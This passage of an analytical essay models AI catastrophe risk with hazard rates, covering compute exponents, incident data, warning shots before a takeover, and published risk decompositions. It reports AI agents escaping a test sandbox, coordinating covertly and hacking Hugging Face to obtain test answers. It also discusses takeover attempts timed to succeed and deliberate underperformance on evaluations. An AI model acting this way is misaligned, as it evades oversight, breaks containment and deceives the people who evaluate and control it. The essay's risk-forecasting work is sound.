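| Logistic, levels off at 200% a year | From 11× to 89× | 47% | 51% |
| Logistic, levels off at 20% a year | Never | 80% | 75% |
| Constant per unit of log compute | Never | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Both hazards constant per unit of log compute | Never | 91% | 91% |

A threshold makes sense if AI systems below a certain ability can't help design a pathogen. B's hazard today is then zero instead of 0.2 percent. A threshold at ten times today's compute barely matters, because B was unlikely to occur before that point anyway. One at 100 times matters a lot, because with yearly quadrupling there is a 76 percent chance that A happens before compute reaches it.

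A logistic curve makes sense if something other than AI eventually limits the danger, such as the number of people who want to start a pandemic. The curve in the table is h_B = M/(1 + (M/b − 1)·C^(−2)). It starts at b, grows roughly with the square of compute at first and then levels off at a ceiling, M. With a ceiling of 20 percent a year, B's hazard never exceeds about half of A's. With this curve, faster growth *raises* A's share from 75 to 80 percent, because A's hazard keeps climbing after B's has leveled off.

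If hazard is constant per unit of log compute, each doubling of compute carries the same risk. When compute grows exponentially, doublings arrive at a steady pace, so the hazard per year is constant. If both hazards take this form, the chance of either catastrophe within three years is 6 percent, compared with 98 percent under the two power laws, even though either model can fit today's hazards perfectly.

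Tom Davidson used this last form in a 2021 forecast of when developers will build AGI. He treated history as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains his three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1 percent increase in total researcher-years, and a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. A summary from Open Philanthropy, which published the forecast, uses a doubling of compute as an example, which is the same form with a larger unit. If compute quadruples every year, each year contains 139 increases of 1 percent.

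Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he defined trials by calendar years, 8 percent by researcher-years and 15 percent by compute. He gave the three definitions equal weight. These estimates are for AGI, not catastrophe, but they show that the choice of definition can nearly quadruple the estimate even when one analyst uses the same reference classes.

In Davidson's model, the forecaster also lowers the estimated chance of success per trial after failures. Epoch AI explains that someone who starts at 1 in 100 might drop to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures, or only to 1 in 110 if they were more confident at the start. The estimated hazard can therefore fall with each uneventful year, even if the true chance per trial never changes.

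### Estimating an exponent from incidents

Modellers mostly choose these curves by judgment. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff, and the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially, with three quarters of the hazard in the second half. That is three times as much as in the first half, so the hazard per unit of capability grows ninefold from start to finish. This growth is an assumption of the model and isn't based on any data set.

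Records of AI incidents are the obvious data to use. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives 149 for 2023, so the count grew by about 56 percent a year. If worldwide AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year over the same period, as Epoch AI estimates, the exponent would be ln 1.56/ln 3.3, or 0.37. Using the 5-fold yearly growth of the largest training runs instead would give 0.28.

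These exponents deserve very little trust. Any two quantities that grow over time will produce an exponent, even if neither affects the other. The number of people using AI and press interest in its failures also grew over these years. Stanford HAI notes that human editors review the database's entries and that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* considers the counts severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report. Underreporting would alter the exponents only if its rate changed over time.

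Other counts give different trends. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8 percent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, although those affected tended to report more of them in 2025. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from the news. Stanford HAI puts the monitor's highest monthly count of incidents at 435, in January 2026, while *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports a peak of 844 in early 2024. The figures probably differ because the second also includes hazards, which are cases where AI could have caused harm. Whether early 2024 or early 2026 looks worse can therefore depend on whether hazards are counted.

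*Supervision policies* also projects the monthly count to 2030, with scenarios ranging from below current levels to more than 2,500 a month. The projections extrapolate over time under different assumptions about regulation, so they cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that changed.

For the two-catastrophe model, it would be better to compare two kinds of incident in the same database. The slope of the log-odds is α − β, so estimating it requires only the mix of incidents, not the total. Anything that affects the reporting of both kinds equally cancels. A rough calculation suggests that estimating the slope to within ±0.4 with 95 percent confidence takes about 230 incidents, if they split about evenly between the two kinds and spread evenly over a tenfold range of compute (on a log scale).

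The AI Incident Database has enough entries to estimate a trend in the mix of incidents, but the examples in the *AI Index* include deepfake romance scams, fake shop websites and a chatbot that praised Hitler. A trend in the mix of such cases is little evidence about pandemics or loss of control, unless somebody can show that the small events and the large ones share causes.

Comparing databases does not solve the problem. *The Watchtower Imperative* also cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89 percent in a year. Taken at face value, this gives an exponent of 0.53 for deliberate misuse, higher than the 0.37 for incidents in general. But CrowdStrike and the database count different things in different ways, so the biases no longer cancel.

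### Why a capability score is not a hazard rate

Benchmark scores are no substitute for hazards, even though capability is much easier to measure than catastrophe. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it, and its pilot study shows how much has to happen between capability and catastrophe.

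Cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would create working malware with an AI model's help. They made an estimate for each of five tasks from a hacking benchmark, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 and 330 minutes to solve these tasks. Without AI, the chance was 25 percent. The experts put it at 30 to 35 percent with the models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

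According to tests that Murray and colleagues cite, models at the time reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes. Going from 32 to 330 minutes is about a tenfold increase in difficulty, and the estimated chance of success grows by a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 over that range. If this growth follows a power law in task length, the exponent would be between 0.06 and 0.33. The evidence is thin, since only seven experts answered every question and the analysis left out two who had misunderstood the task.

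Malware creation is also only one step of an attack. The hazard rate of successful attacks is the number of groups, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step. A benchmark score might help estimate one of those factors. If AI made attacks so cheap that criminals tried ten times as often, the hazard would rise tenfold without any change in the score. The chance of success must level off because it cannot exceed 1, but the number of attempts may keep growing.

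*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this approach to full risk models. It describes a direct mapping from capabilities to risk as desirable, but relies on experts to estimate each parameter at five levels of capability. A risk model often has tens of parameters, so it can require a hundred or more separate estimates, all based on expert judgment rather than observed frequencies.

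Capability also doesn't measure what a system tends to do with its abilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats means, which is roughly capability, as one of three risk factors for harmful actions that AI systems take on their own initiative. It adds that a low score might mislead, because a model might deliberately underperform or gain abilities later from better tools. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests 15 models on human-rights scenarios, more capable models were not reliably safer. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points of capability but lowered the harm score (higher is safer) by 0.09. Two upgrades from Gemini 3 Flash each added about 0.6 points of capability but raised the harm score by only 0.11 and 0.05. If each answer is about as risky as before but people use the better model for more tasks and more important ones,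 total harm still rises.

The relation between compute and capability, at least, has measured exponents. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how the time horizon of AI agents grows with training compute. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to hold the training algorithms fixed. The time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

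The exponent again depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments as well as training, grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon from 2018 to 2025. That gives an exponent close to 1, because algorithms improved along with compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3.5 each year, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, the time horizon would lengthen by 78 percent a year even if training runs stopped growing, and a hazard that followed it would rise too.

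Suppose that in the earlier example A's hazard is proportional to the time horizon and B's to its square. With algorithms fixed, the hazards then grow as training compute to the powers 0.454 and 0.908. They cross at 159 times today's compute instead of 10, after 3.7 years instead of 1.7, and A comes first in 46 percent of cases instead of 35 percent. How the hazards depend on the time horizon is still a guess.

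The closest measured parallel to two causes with unequal exponents comes from ordinary errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits AI models' errors into bias, meaning consistent mistakes, and variance, meaning mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias, and erratic failure as variance. The share of error due to variance works like a cause share. If both kinds of error follow power laws in model size, the log-odds of one against the other are again a straight line in the logarithm of model size.

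In tests on general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors from both bias and variance. The questions were grouped by how long a model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, variance shrank faster than bias, so its share of the error fell. On the hardest, variance shrank more slowly than bias and its share rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, where small models learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias again fell much faster than variance as the models grew.

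Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also expect that badly specified training goals could reverse this, since larger models would not correct that kind of bias. Their finding that the sign of the slope changed with task difficulty is a bigger problem for estimating hazards. A forecaster who estimated α − β from today's failures on easy tasks could get the direction wrong for the hard tasks on which a catastrophe would depend.

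## A smaller AI disaster before a loss of control

So far, catastrophe B has been large enough to end AI development. A smaller disaster would leave development running, and it might frighten governments into preventing a larger one. People who write about AI risk call this a warning shot. Here, a warning event is an AI disaster short of existential catastrophe that could alert society to a larger one, and a takeover is catastrophe A, the permanent loss of control. Some people who work on AI policy base their plans on a warning coming first. How safe it is to rely on that depends heavily on the deadline, even if warnings are much more common than takeovers.

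### How many warnings come first

At today's compute, let w be the hazard of a warning and x the hazard of a takeover, and let both grow by the same factor, as in the equal-growth model. We can then use the exposure G to measure time for both. Several warnings can occur, but a takeover ends the sequence. For now, we assume that warnings change nothing.

Whenever something happens, it is a takeover with probability x/(w + x) and a warning with probability w/(w + x). With no deadline, the chance of at least one warning before the takeover is therefore:

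P(at least one earlier warning) = w/(w + x)

After a warning, the same two hazards apply again, so the number of warnings before a takeover follows a geometric distribution, like the number of tails before the first head when someone keeps flipping a biased coin:

P(exactly n warnings, then takeover) = (w/(w + x))ⁿ × x/(w + x)

Suppose warnings are three times as likely as takeovers, so w = 3x. Then 75 percent of takeovers come after at least one warning: 19 percent after exactly one, 14 percent after two, and 42 percent after three or more. The other 25 percent come without a warning. The average number of warnings before a takeover is three. Even after ten warnings, the average number still to come is three, because in this model a warning is not a sign that the takeover is getting closer.

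A forecaster usually has a deadline, such as 2040, and wants to know whether a takeover before then would come with a warning. The chance that a takeover happens within the window and is the first event is the competing-risks formula from before, x/(w + x) × (1 − e^(−(w+x)G)). The chance that a takeover happens within the window at all is 1 − e^(−xG), since warnings don't stop it. Dividing one by the other gives:

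P(no earlier warning, given takeover in the window) = x/(w + x) × (1 − e^(−(w+x)G)) / (1 − e^(−xG))

The table applies this to w = 3x. The last column gives the chance of at least one warning if no takeover happens by the deadline.

| Chance of takeover within the window | Earlier warning, given takeover | Warning, given no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 53% | 87.5% |
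| 90% | 72% | 99.9% |
| No deadline | 75% | – |

If someone thinks that warnings are three times as likely as takeovers and that a takeover has a 10 percent chance of happening by 2040, they should expect 86 percent of those takeovers to come without warning.

This is because a low-risk window holds few events of any kind. If the chance of takeover is 10 percent, its cumulative hazard is 0.105, and the expected number of warnings is three times that, or 0.32. A takeover inside such a window falls, on average, about halfway through the exposure, so about 0.16 warnings are expected before it, which gives roughly the 14 percent in the table. Without a deadline, an average of three warnings come before the takeover. Counting only takeovers that happen before a deadline selects early ones, which leave less time for warnings.

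A warning also has to come early enough for governments to do something. Suppose compute has been growing exponentially for a long time, both hazards are proportional to it, and compute grows by a factor c over the period of notice that governments need. When that period began, the exposure was 1/c of what it is at the takeover. With no deadline, the chance of a warning by then is:

P(warning with enough notice) = w/(w + cx)

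If w = 3x and compute quadruples every year, 60 percent of takeovers have a warning at least six months ahead, 43 percent at least a year ahead and 16 percent at least two years ahead. The chance of at least six years' notice is less than 0.1 percent, but it would be 27 percent if compute doubled only every two years.

### Whether dangerous systems give warnings

The model assumes that the same set of systems produces both warnings and takeovers, which some people who worry about takeovers deny. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argues that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" because an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that let people switch it off in time. It concludes that any disaster people survive must come from a much weaker system. It also argues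 that the damage should not be expected to grow gradually, and compares this to primates, which did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon when they were a tenth of the way to becoming human.

This argument gives less reason to expect no warning than it seems to. Suppose a takeover is impossible until compute passes some threshold, and warnings stop at the same point. Exposure before the threshold can then produce only warnings. If the expected number of warnings in that period is one, the chance of at least one is 63 percent; if it is two, the chance is 86 percent. The site answers "Maybe" to the question in its title, and its stronger claim is that people would draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak system.

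When compute quadruples yearly, three quarters of the exposure before the threshold falls in the final year, so most of the warnings come with less than a year left to respond.

Another argument is that early takeover attempts would tend to fail. If an AI system might attempt a takeover only when it thought its chances were good, the weak systems that try will mostly be those that overrate themselves, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Suppose half of all systems have a 20 percent chance of success and the other half 60 percent, and a system tries whenever it believes its chance exceeds 50 percent. If every system judged its chance correctly, only the stronger half would try, and 40 percent of attempts would fail. If each system's estimate were equally likely to be 40 points too high or too low, half of each group would try, and 60 percent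 of attempts would fail.

Failed attempts fit the model directly. If attempts have hazard v and each succeeds with probability p, then w = v(1 − p) and x = vp, so w/(w + x) is 1 − p, the chance that an attempt fails. If 25 percent of attempts succeed, w = 3x.

But p can rise over time. Developers will try to stop their systems from attempting anything, and the better they are at this, the more capable the system will be when their controls fail. Patient systems would also wait until they were likely to succeed. Both effects raise p for the first attempt that gets past the controls. If p rose from 25 to 75 percent, the chance of a failed first attempt would drop from 75 to 25 percent. Good security can therefore prevent many of the warnings along with much of the danger, and a record without incidents would then be a poor guide to whether a later attempt would succeed.

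### What a warning reveals

So far we have treated both hazards as known. In reality nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, and a warning would be evidence about that. We can represent this by multiplying both hazards by the same unknown positive number Z, which is high in a dangerous world and low in a safe one. A gamma distribution with mean 1 is a convenient choice for Z. Its variance is 1/k, where k is the shape parameter, so a smaller k means the forecaster is more uncertain.

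Two updates follow. If a period passes with neither a warning nor a takeover, dangerous worlds become less plausible, and the expected value of Z falls from 1 to k/(k + (w + x)G). If a warning then happens, each possible value of Z gains weight in proportion to its size, because a world with twice the hazard is twice as likely to produce a warning at that moment. For a gamma distribution, this reweighting raises the shape from k to k + 1 and changes nothing else. The expected value becomes (k + 1)/(k + (w + x)G). Dividing the new value by the old one gives:

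jump in estimated takeover hazard when a warning occurs = 1 + 1/k

With k = 1, the first warning doubles the estimated hazard of takeover. With k = 4 it raises the estimate by a quarter, and with k = 0.25 it multiplies the estimate by five. Later warnings have a smaller proportional effect. With k = 1, the second raises the estimate by half and the third raises it by a third.

In the same model, P(A given B) can be well above P(A) even when neither event affects the other. Averaging e^(−ZH) over the gamma distribution gives a survival probability of (1 + H/k)^(−k). If k = 1 and two catastrophes each have an average cumulative hazard of 1, the chance of avoiding A is 1/(1 + 1), so P(A) = 1/2, and likewise P(B) = 1/2. The chance of avoiding both is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, so the chance that both happen is also 1/3. P(A given B) is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. Learning that B happened raises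 the probability of A from 50 to 67 percent only because B is evidence that Z is high.

Shared uncertainty also changes the figures for warnings, but only when there is a deadline. With k = 1 and w = 3x, a takeover in a window with 50 percent risk follows a warning in 60 percent of cases, up from 53 percent. In a window with 10 percent risk, the figure rises from 14 to 23 percent. The figures rise because a takeover before the deadline is evidence that Z is high, and warnings are more common when Z is high. Without a deadline, the figure is still 75 percent because Z cancels.

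All of this depends on the same unknown factor affecting both small disasters and takeovers. If the number of small disasters depends mostly on how careless companies are with chatbots, while the takeover hazard depends on something else, then a small disaster is little evidence that a takeover is likely, and a long period without one is little evidence that it is unlikely.

Some forecasters have answered questions of this kind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked two groups for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for the same probability given that some other event happens first. One group was experts who were worried about AI, and the other was superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-term questions, who were mostly sceptical. Without any such condition, the experts' average was 17 percent and the superforecasters'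 was 0.25 percent.

In both groups, the most informative event by 2030 was "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems stop a substantial number of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online or getting certain housing or jobs. Supposing it happened, the experts multiplied their risk estimates by 1.9 on average, and the superforecasters multiplied theirs by 13.4. The experts' multiplier would raise a 17 percent risk to 32 percent, and k would be roughly 1 if all of that increase came from a shared Z.

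The second number, 13.4, cannot describe any single forecaster with the group's average views. The superforecasters gave the event a 16 percent chance on average. For a forecaster with that estimate, learning that the event had happened could multiply the risk of catastrophe by at most 1/0.16, or 6.25, because the probability of both the event and a catastrophe cannot exceed the total probability of catastrophe. The 13.4 is an average of individual ratios, and forecasters who thought the event very unlikely could have much larger ratios. McCaslin and colleagues also report that one strongly positive opinion raised the question's ranking. Only five experts and eight superforecasters answered it, so the direction of the update is more reliable than its size.

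The experts would also multiply their risk estimate by 0.6 if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050. One would expect this if the absence of such a shutdown were evidence of a safer world.

Less formal guesses can also contain hidden assumptions about shared uncertainty. In about 2022, one researcher who expected little good from warnings put the chance of ever seeing one at 12 percent, counting only events about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly. He gave 6 percent to a warning more than six years before AI destroys or saves the world, and 10 percent to one within the last six years. These add up to 16 percent, so they are consistent with his total only if there is a 4 percent chance of both. An early warning would then raise the chance of a late one from 10 to 67 percent. He may not have intended such a strong connection,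 as he called the numbers unstable himself. Another forecaster, who supposed that AI would destroy civilisation by default, put the chance of at least one warning at 75 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from what each of them would count as a warning.

### When society responds

A warning might also change the hazard itself. Let the first warning multiply the takeover hazard by ρ from then on. A value of 0.5 means that new safeguards halve it, and a value of 2 means that panic or an arms race doubles it. The chance of takeover within the window is 1 minus the chance of escaping, and there are two ways to escape. Either nothing happens at all, or a warning comes first and the world then survives the changed hazard for the rest of the window. Adding up over all the moments at which the warning could come gives:

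P(takeover) = 1 − e^(−(w+x)G) − w/(w + x − ρx) × (e^(−ρxG) − e^(−(w+x)G))

Here are the results for w = 3x, with ordinary known hazards again.

| Takeover hazard after the first warning | Risk if it would otherwise be 50% | Risk if it would otherwise be 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23.4% | 8.6% |
| Half | 38.5% | 9.3% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 10% |
| Double | 65.6% | 11.3% |

Halving the hazard after a warning cuts a 50 percent risk to 38.5 percent. Halving it today would cut the risk to 29.3 percent, so waiting for a warning adds about 9 percentage points. Even a perfect response to a warning leaves a risk of 23.4 percent, because the takeover sometimes comes first. In the window with a 10 percent risk, a perfect response prevents only one takeover in seven, because most takeovers there come without a warning.

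The halving is also optimistic, since many disasters lead to no useful policy. For a disaster to lead to one, people have to notice it, blame AI for it, and want less AI development rather than more. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready.

People would certainly notice a pandemic, but scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a criminal used AI to design a virus might be harder still. The developer might have kept no record of the conversations, or the attacker might have spread the work over several accounts and models. Even if investigators established the cause, governments might respond by funding AI tools to detect the next pathogen. The attention a cyberattack gets depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the technical damage. In 2021, a ransomware attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's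 controls, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours and left little impression outside the security field.

If only one warning in five halved the loss-of-control hazard and the rest changed nothing, the effective warning hazard would drop from 3x to 0.6x, and a 50 percent risk of losing control would fall only to 46.4 percent.

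If Anyone Builds It uses COVID-19 as its main example of a wasted warning. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Even after a pandemic that might have started with a laboratory leak, such research continued largely unrestricted worldwide as of August 2025. The site suggests that the politics may have become harder. It also imagines that AI companies might respond to a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon by saying that the danger was always bad actors, and that this is a reason to hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

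The site itself gives a counterexample, the American response to September 11, which included toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Similarly, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the system involved was nowhere near superintelligent, provided that enough people in government already wanted a ban. In the model's terms, preparation lowers ρ before any warning.

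Whether engineers can learn from a failure matters too. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced the likely cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. According to the site, AI companies cannot do this because nobody understands a model well enough to find the equivalent of the worn wire, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. That argument doesn't cover every response, since a government can restrict a technology without understanding why it failed. But poor understanding does make targeted fixes harder, and restrictions tend to have bigger drawbacks than fixes.

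The researcher who gave warnings a 12 percent chance also guessed that a warning in 2023 would have an 85 percent chance of having no major effect, a 12 percent chance of making things a lot worse and a 3 percent chance of making them a lot better. His reasons included badly aimed regulation that becomes hard to remove, rules that slow careful developers more than reckless ones, and a rush of new investment by people who have just learned how powerful AI is. If "a lot worse" means doubling the takeover hazard and "a lot better" means halving it, which is our reading and not his, a 50 percent risk rises only to 51.5 percent, even though a major effect is four times as likely to be bad as good.

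Company leaders might respond differently once the evidence is concrete. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum essay, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules for it. Even a disaster that harmed many people might not meet his standard if it was too confusing to show a particular danger.

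Forecasts like those of McCaslin and colleagues are hard to interpret because a warning is evidence of a higher hazard, but society's response to it can reduce the hazard. With k = 1, a warning doubles the estimated hazard. If society then halves the actual hazard, the estimate returns to its level before the warning. Someone who compared only those two estimates would wrongly conclude that the response had achieved nothing.

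The type of warning seems to determine which effect is stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of debate between 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the worried group's was 20 percent. They disagreed, among other things, about how adequately society would respond to the danger. When asked to suppose that AI caused escalating disasters with many deaths, the worried group lowered its estimate, mostly because it expected society to react, while the sceptics raised theirs. Yet the experts in *Conditional Trees*, many of whom belonged to the same worried group, raised their estimates when asked to suppose administrative disempowerment. Perhaps they thought that a society whose AI systems already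 restrict voting and bank accounts would find it harder to fight back than one that had suffered many deaths. With so few respondents, chance could also explain the difference.

### The break-in of July 2026

These questions were about hypothetical events until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As CBS News reported in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, about 1,200 agents used a covert message board and 700 of them took part in the attack. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, the agents were looking for the solutions to the test they had been set. They were not trying to take over anything. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it.

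Whether this was a warning event depends on the definition. It falls far short of a disaster a tenth the size of September 11. It comes much closer to meeting the definition of a "power-seeking behavior warning shot" from McCaslin and colleagues, which requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI system costing over $5 million after it seeks power in one of several ways, including hacking. It is unclear whether OpenAI's reaction counts as an attempt to disable the system. If it does, the experts' 2023 answers imply that their risk estimate should rise by a factor of 1.4, from 17 to about 24 percent. But the experts were answering about an event they had to imagine. Someone who already feared AI may have pictured a system fighting its own shutdown, while a sceptic may have pictured an incident that only technically met the criteria.

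*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines an adequate warning shot as one that combines impressive technical ability with actions that make sense only if the system is misaligned and trying to escape. The break-in meets the first condition, since the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw. People can disagree about the second. TechTarget describes a system that pursued its assigned task too doggedly, which sounds like a flawed tool. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the system in a sense knew its makers did not intend this and simply didn't care, according to *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, from the Swedish site Dagens PS.

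The prediction market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* defines a warning shot by its consequences. A single event must directly cause more than two major AI developers to turn sharply towards alignment work at the same time. Traders have put the chance at 18 percent. This definition avoids arguments about what the agents wanted, but it can't be used to test whether society responds to warnings, because an ignored disaster would not count as one.

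It is also hard to tell what caused a response. After the break-in, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their autonomous systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute began studying how the agents had behaved. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also reached outside networks during tests. Less than two months later, CBS News reported, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models to the public. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) traced a wave of public alarm that September to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, rather than to a disaster. The post drew over 110 million views. If one post can move public opinion that much, the takeover hazard could fall without any warning event, and the rate of such posts need not depend on compute.

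The incidents also make counting harder. Researchers later found another message board, on an obscure German wiki, that OpenAI agents had started in May. An incident can alert society only once somebody finds it, so its date in the model is the date of discovery. Discoveries come in clusters because one scandal makes people search for others. Several reports within a few weeks may therefore look like a sharply rising hazard when they partly result from more searching.

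A broad definition of a warning makes w large and the effect of each warning small. Suppose that a takeover would otherwise have a 50 percent chance. If serious disasters are only 0.3 times as likely as takeovers, but the first one halves the takeover hazard, the risk falls to 48.1 percent. If minor incidents are 30 times as likely as takeovers, and the first one cuts the hazard by 5 percent while later ones do nothing, the risk falls to 48.3 percent. But if every minor incident cut the hazard by another 5 percent, the risk would fall to about 35 percent, lower than a single halving achieved with w = 3x. A series of small incidents could therefore reduce the risk more than one shocking disaster, but only if people keep reacting to them. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that they won't, and that by the time AI systems try a little harder to escape, the attempt will no longer be news.

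## Adding dates to a multiplied-out estimate of AI risk

All the models so far start from hazard rates. Many published estimates of AI risk instead multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe, each conditional on the earlier steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this to estimate the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

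| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
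| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and calls it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. If we assume that somebody can build such systems by 2070, we remove the first row, and his original estimate rises from about 5 percent to 7.9 percent.

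The only date in this calculation is the deadline, 2070, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers should live to see whether the claims come true. The same 5.1 percent could come from a hazard of 0.11 percent a year from 2021 onwards, or from no hazard until 2060 and then 0.5 percent a year.

Carlsmith expects AI failures to prompt corrections such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he notes that faster progress would leave less time for them. But his estimate accounts for these effects only through the 40 percent probability he gives the fifth step. Someone who agrees with his reasoning but expects progress to be twice as fast has to guess a new probability for that step.

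### A race with three runners

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and whom Open Philanthropy lists among the winners of its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, objected to this structure in an essay on AI risk. Bates compares Carlsmith's model to a hurdle race with a single runner. If the runner clears every hurdle, humanity is destroyed, so the only question is whether the runner finishes. In reality there are other runners, and the first to finish ends the race. Bates therefore kept Carlsmith's steps, added the time that each takes, and let three outcomes compete:

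- **Out-of-control AI.** This runner has to clear Carlsmith's hurdles.
- **Alignment.** Researchers find a way to make AI systems do what people intend, so reliable that the risk of out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe.** This includes a permanent totalitarian government, which can arise at any time from now, and extinction from something like an asteroid or a pandemic, which counts only after the invention of AI. It also includes people deliberately using AI for mass killing or subjugation, which the model treats as a single gamble with no date.

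The model assumes that somebody builds AI by 2070, so it doesn't count earlier extinctions. It fixes the probability of meeting each condition at the average from a survey that Bates ran in 2022, and varies only the dates. In each of several thousand simulations, it draws the dates at random from the survey answers and records which date comes first.

The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe is 9.8 percent when the steps are multiplied and 6.7 percent in the race. Bates at one point calls this an increase of about 30 percent, but it is a fall of about a third. Some of the missing probability goes to totalitarianism and other disasters, so the fall isn't all good news. Bates acknowledges this but still concludes that humanity is a lot safer once the whole range of alignment dates is taken into account.

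The dates matter because the survey's estimates for catastrophe and alignment are only a few years apart. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. If each date were uncertain by 15 years either way (one standard deviation of a bell curve), alignment would still come first 42 percent of the time, a chance that comparing only the medians would miss.

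The actual answers do not fit bell curves neatly. About 20 percent of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe. Among those who thought alignment was possible within a century, 65 percent expected it to come first. Both percentages can be right only if fewer than half of the respondents thought alignment was possible within a century, so the 2060 median apparently describes a minority. When a respondent gave no date, Bates assumed that alignment was impossible, so the simulation includes worlds in which it never arrives.

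The survey seems to be the one Bates used in an earlier essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, since the descriptions match, including the flaws Bates admits to. If so, it had 42 respondents from online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The sample is small and mostly made up of people who had chosen to think about this danger, and their dates are now four years old. Multiplying the average answers in the earlier essay gives 18.7 percent for out-of-control AI, about twice the starting figure in the race, so the proportional fall is more informative than the 6.7 percent.

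Two problems make even the proportional fall doubtful, and the first is double counting. According to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, some respondents assumed that no other existential catastrophe would happen first, and others did not. If a respondent had already allowed for an earlier catastrophe, the race discounts their estimate for it a second time. Alignment can be counted twice too. Bates wants the steps to cover only the possibility that alignment is trivially easy, with solutions that take work treated as a competing outcome in the race. But a respondent asked how likely an AI system is to disempower humanity would naturally consider whether researchers will have solved alignment by then.

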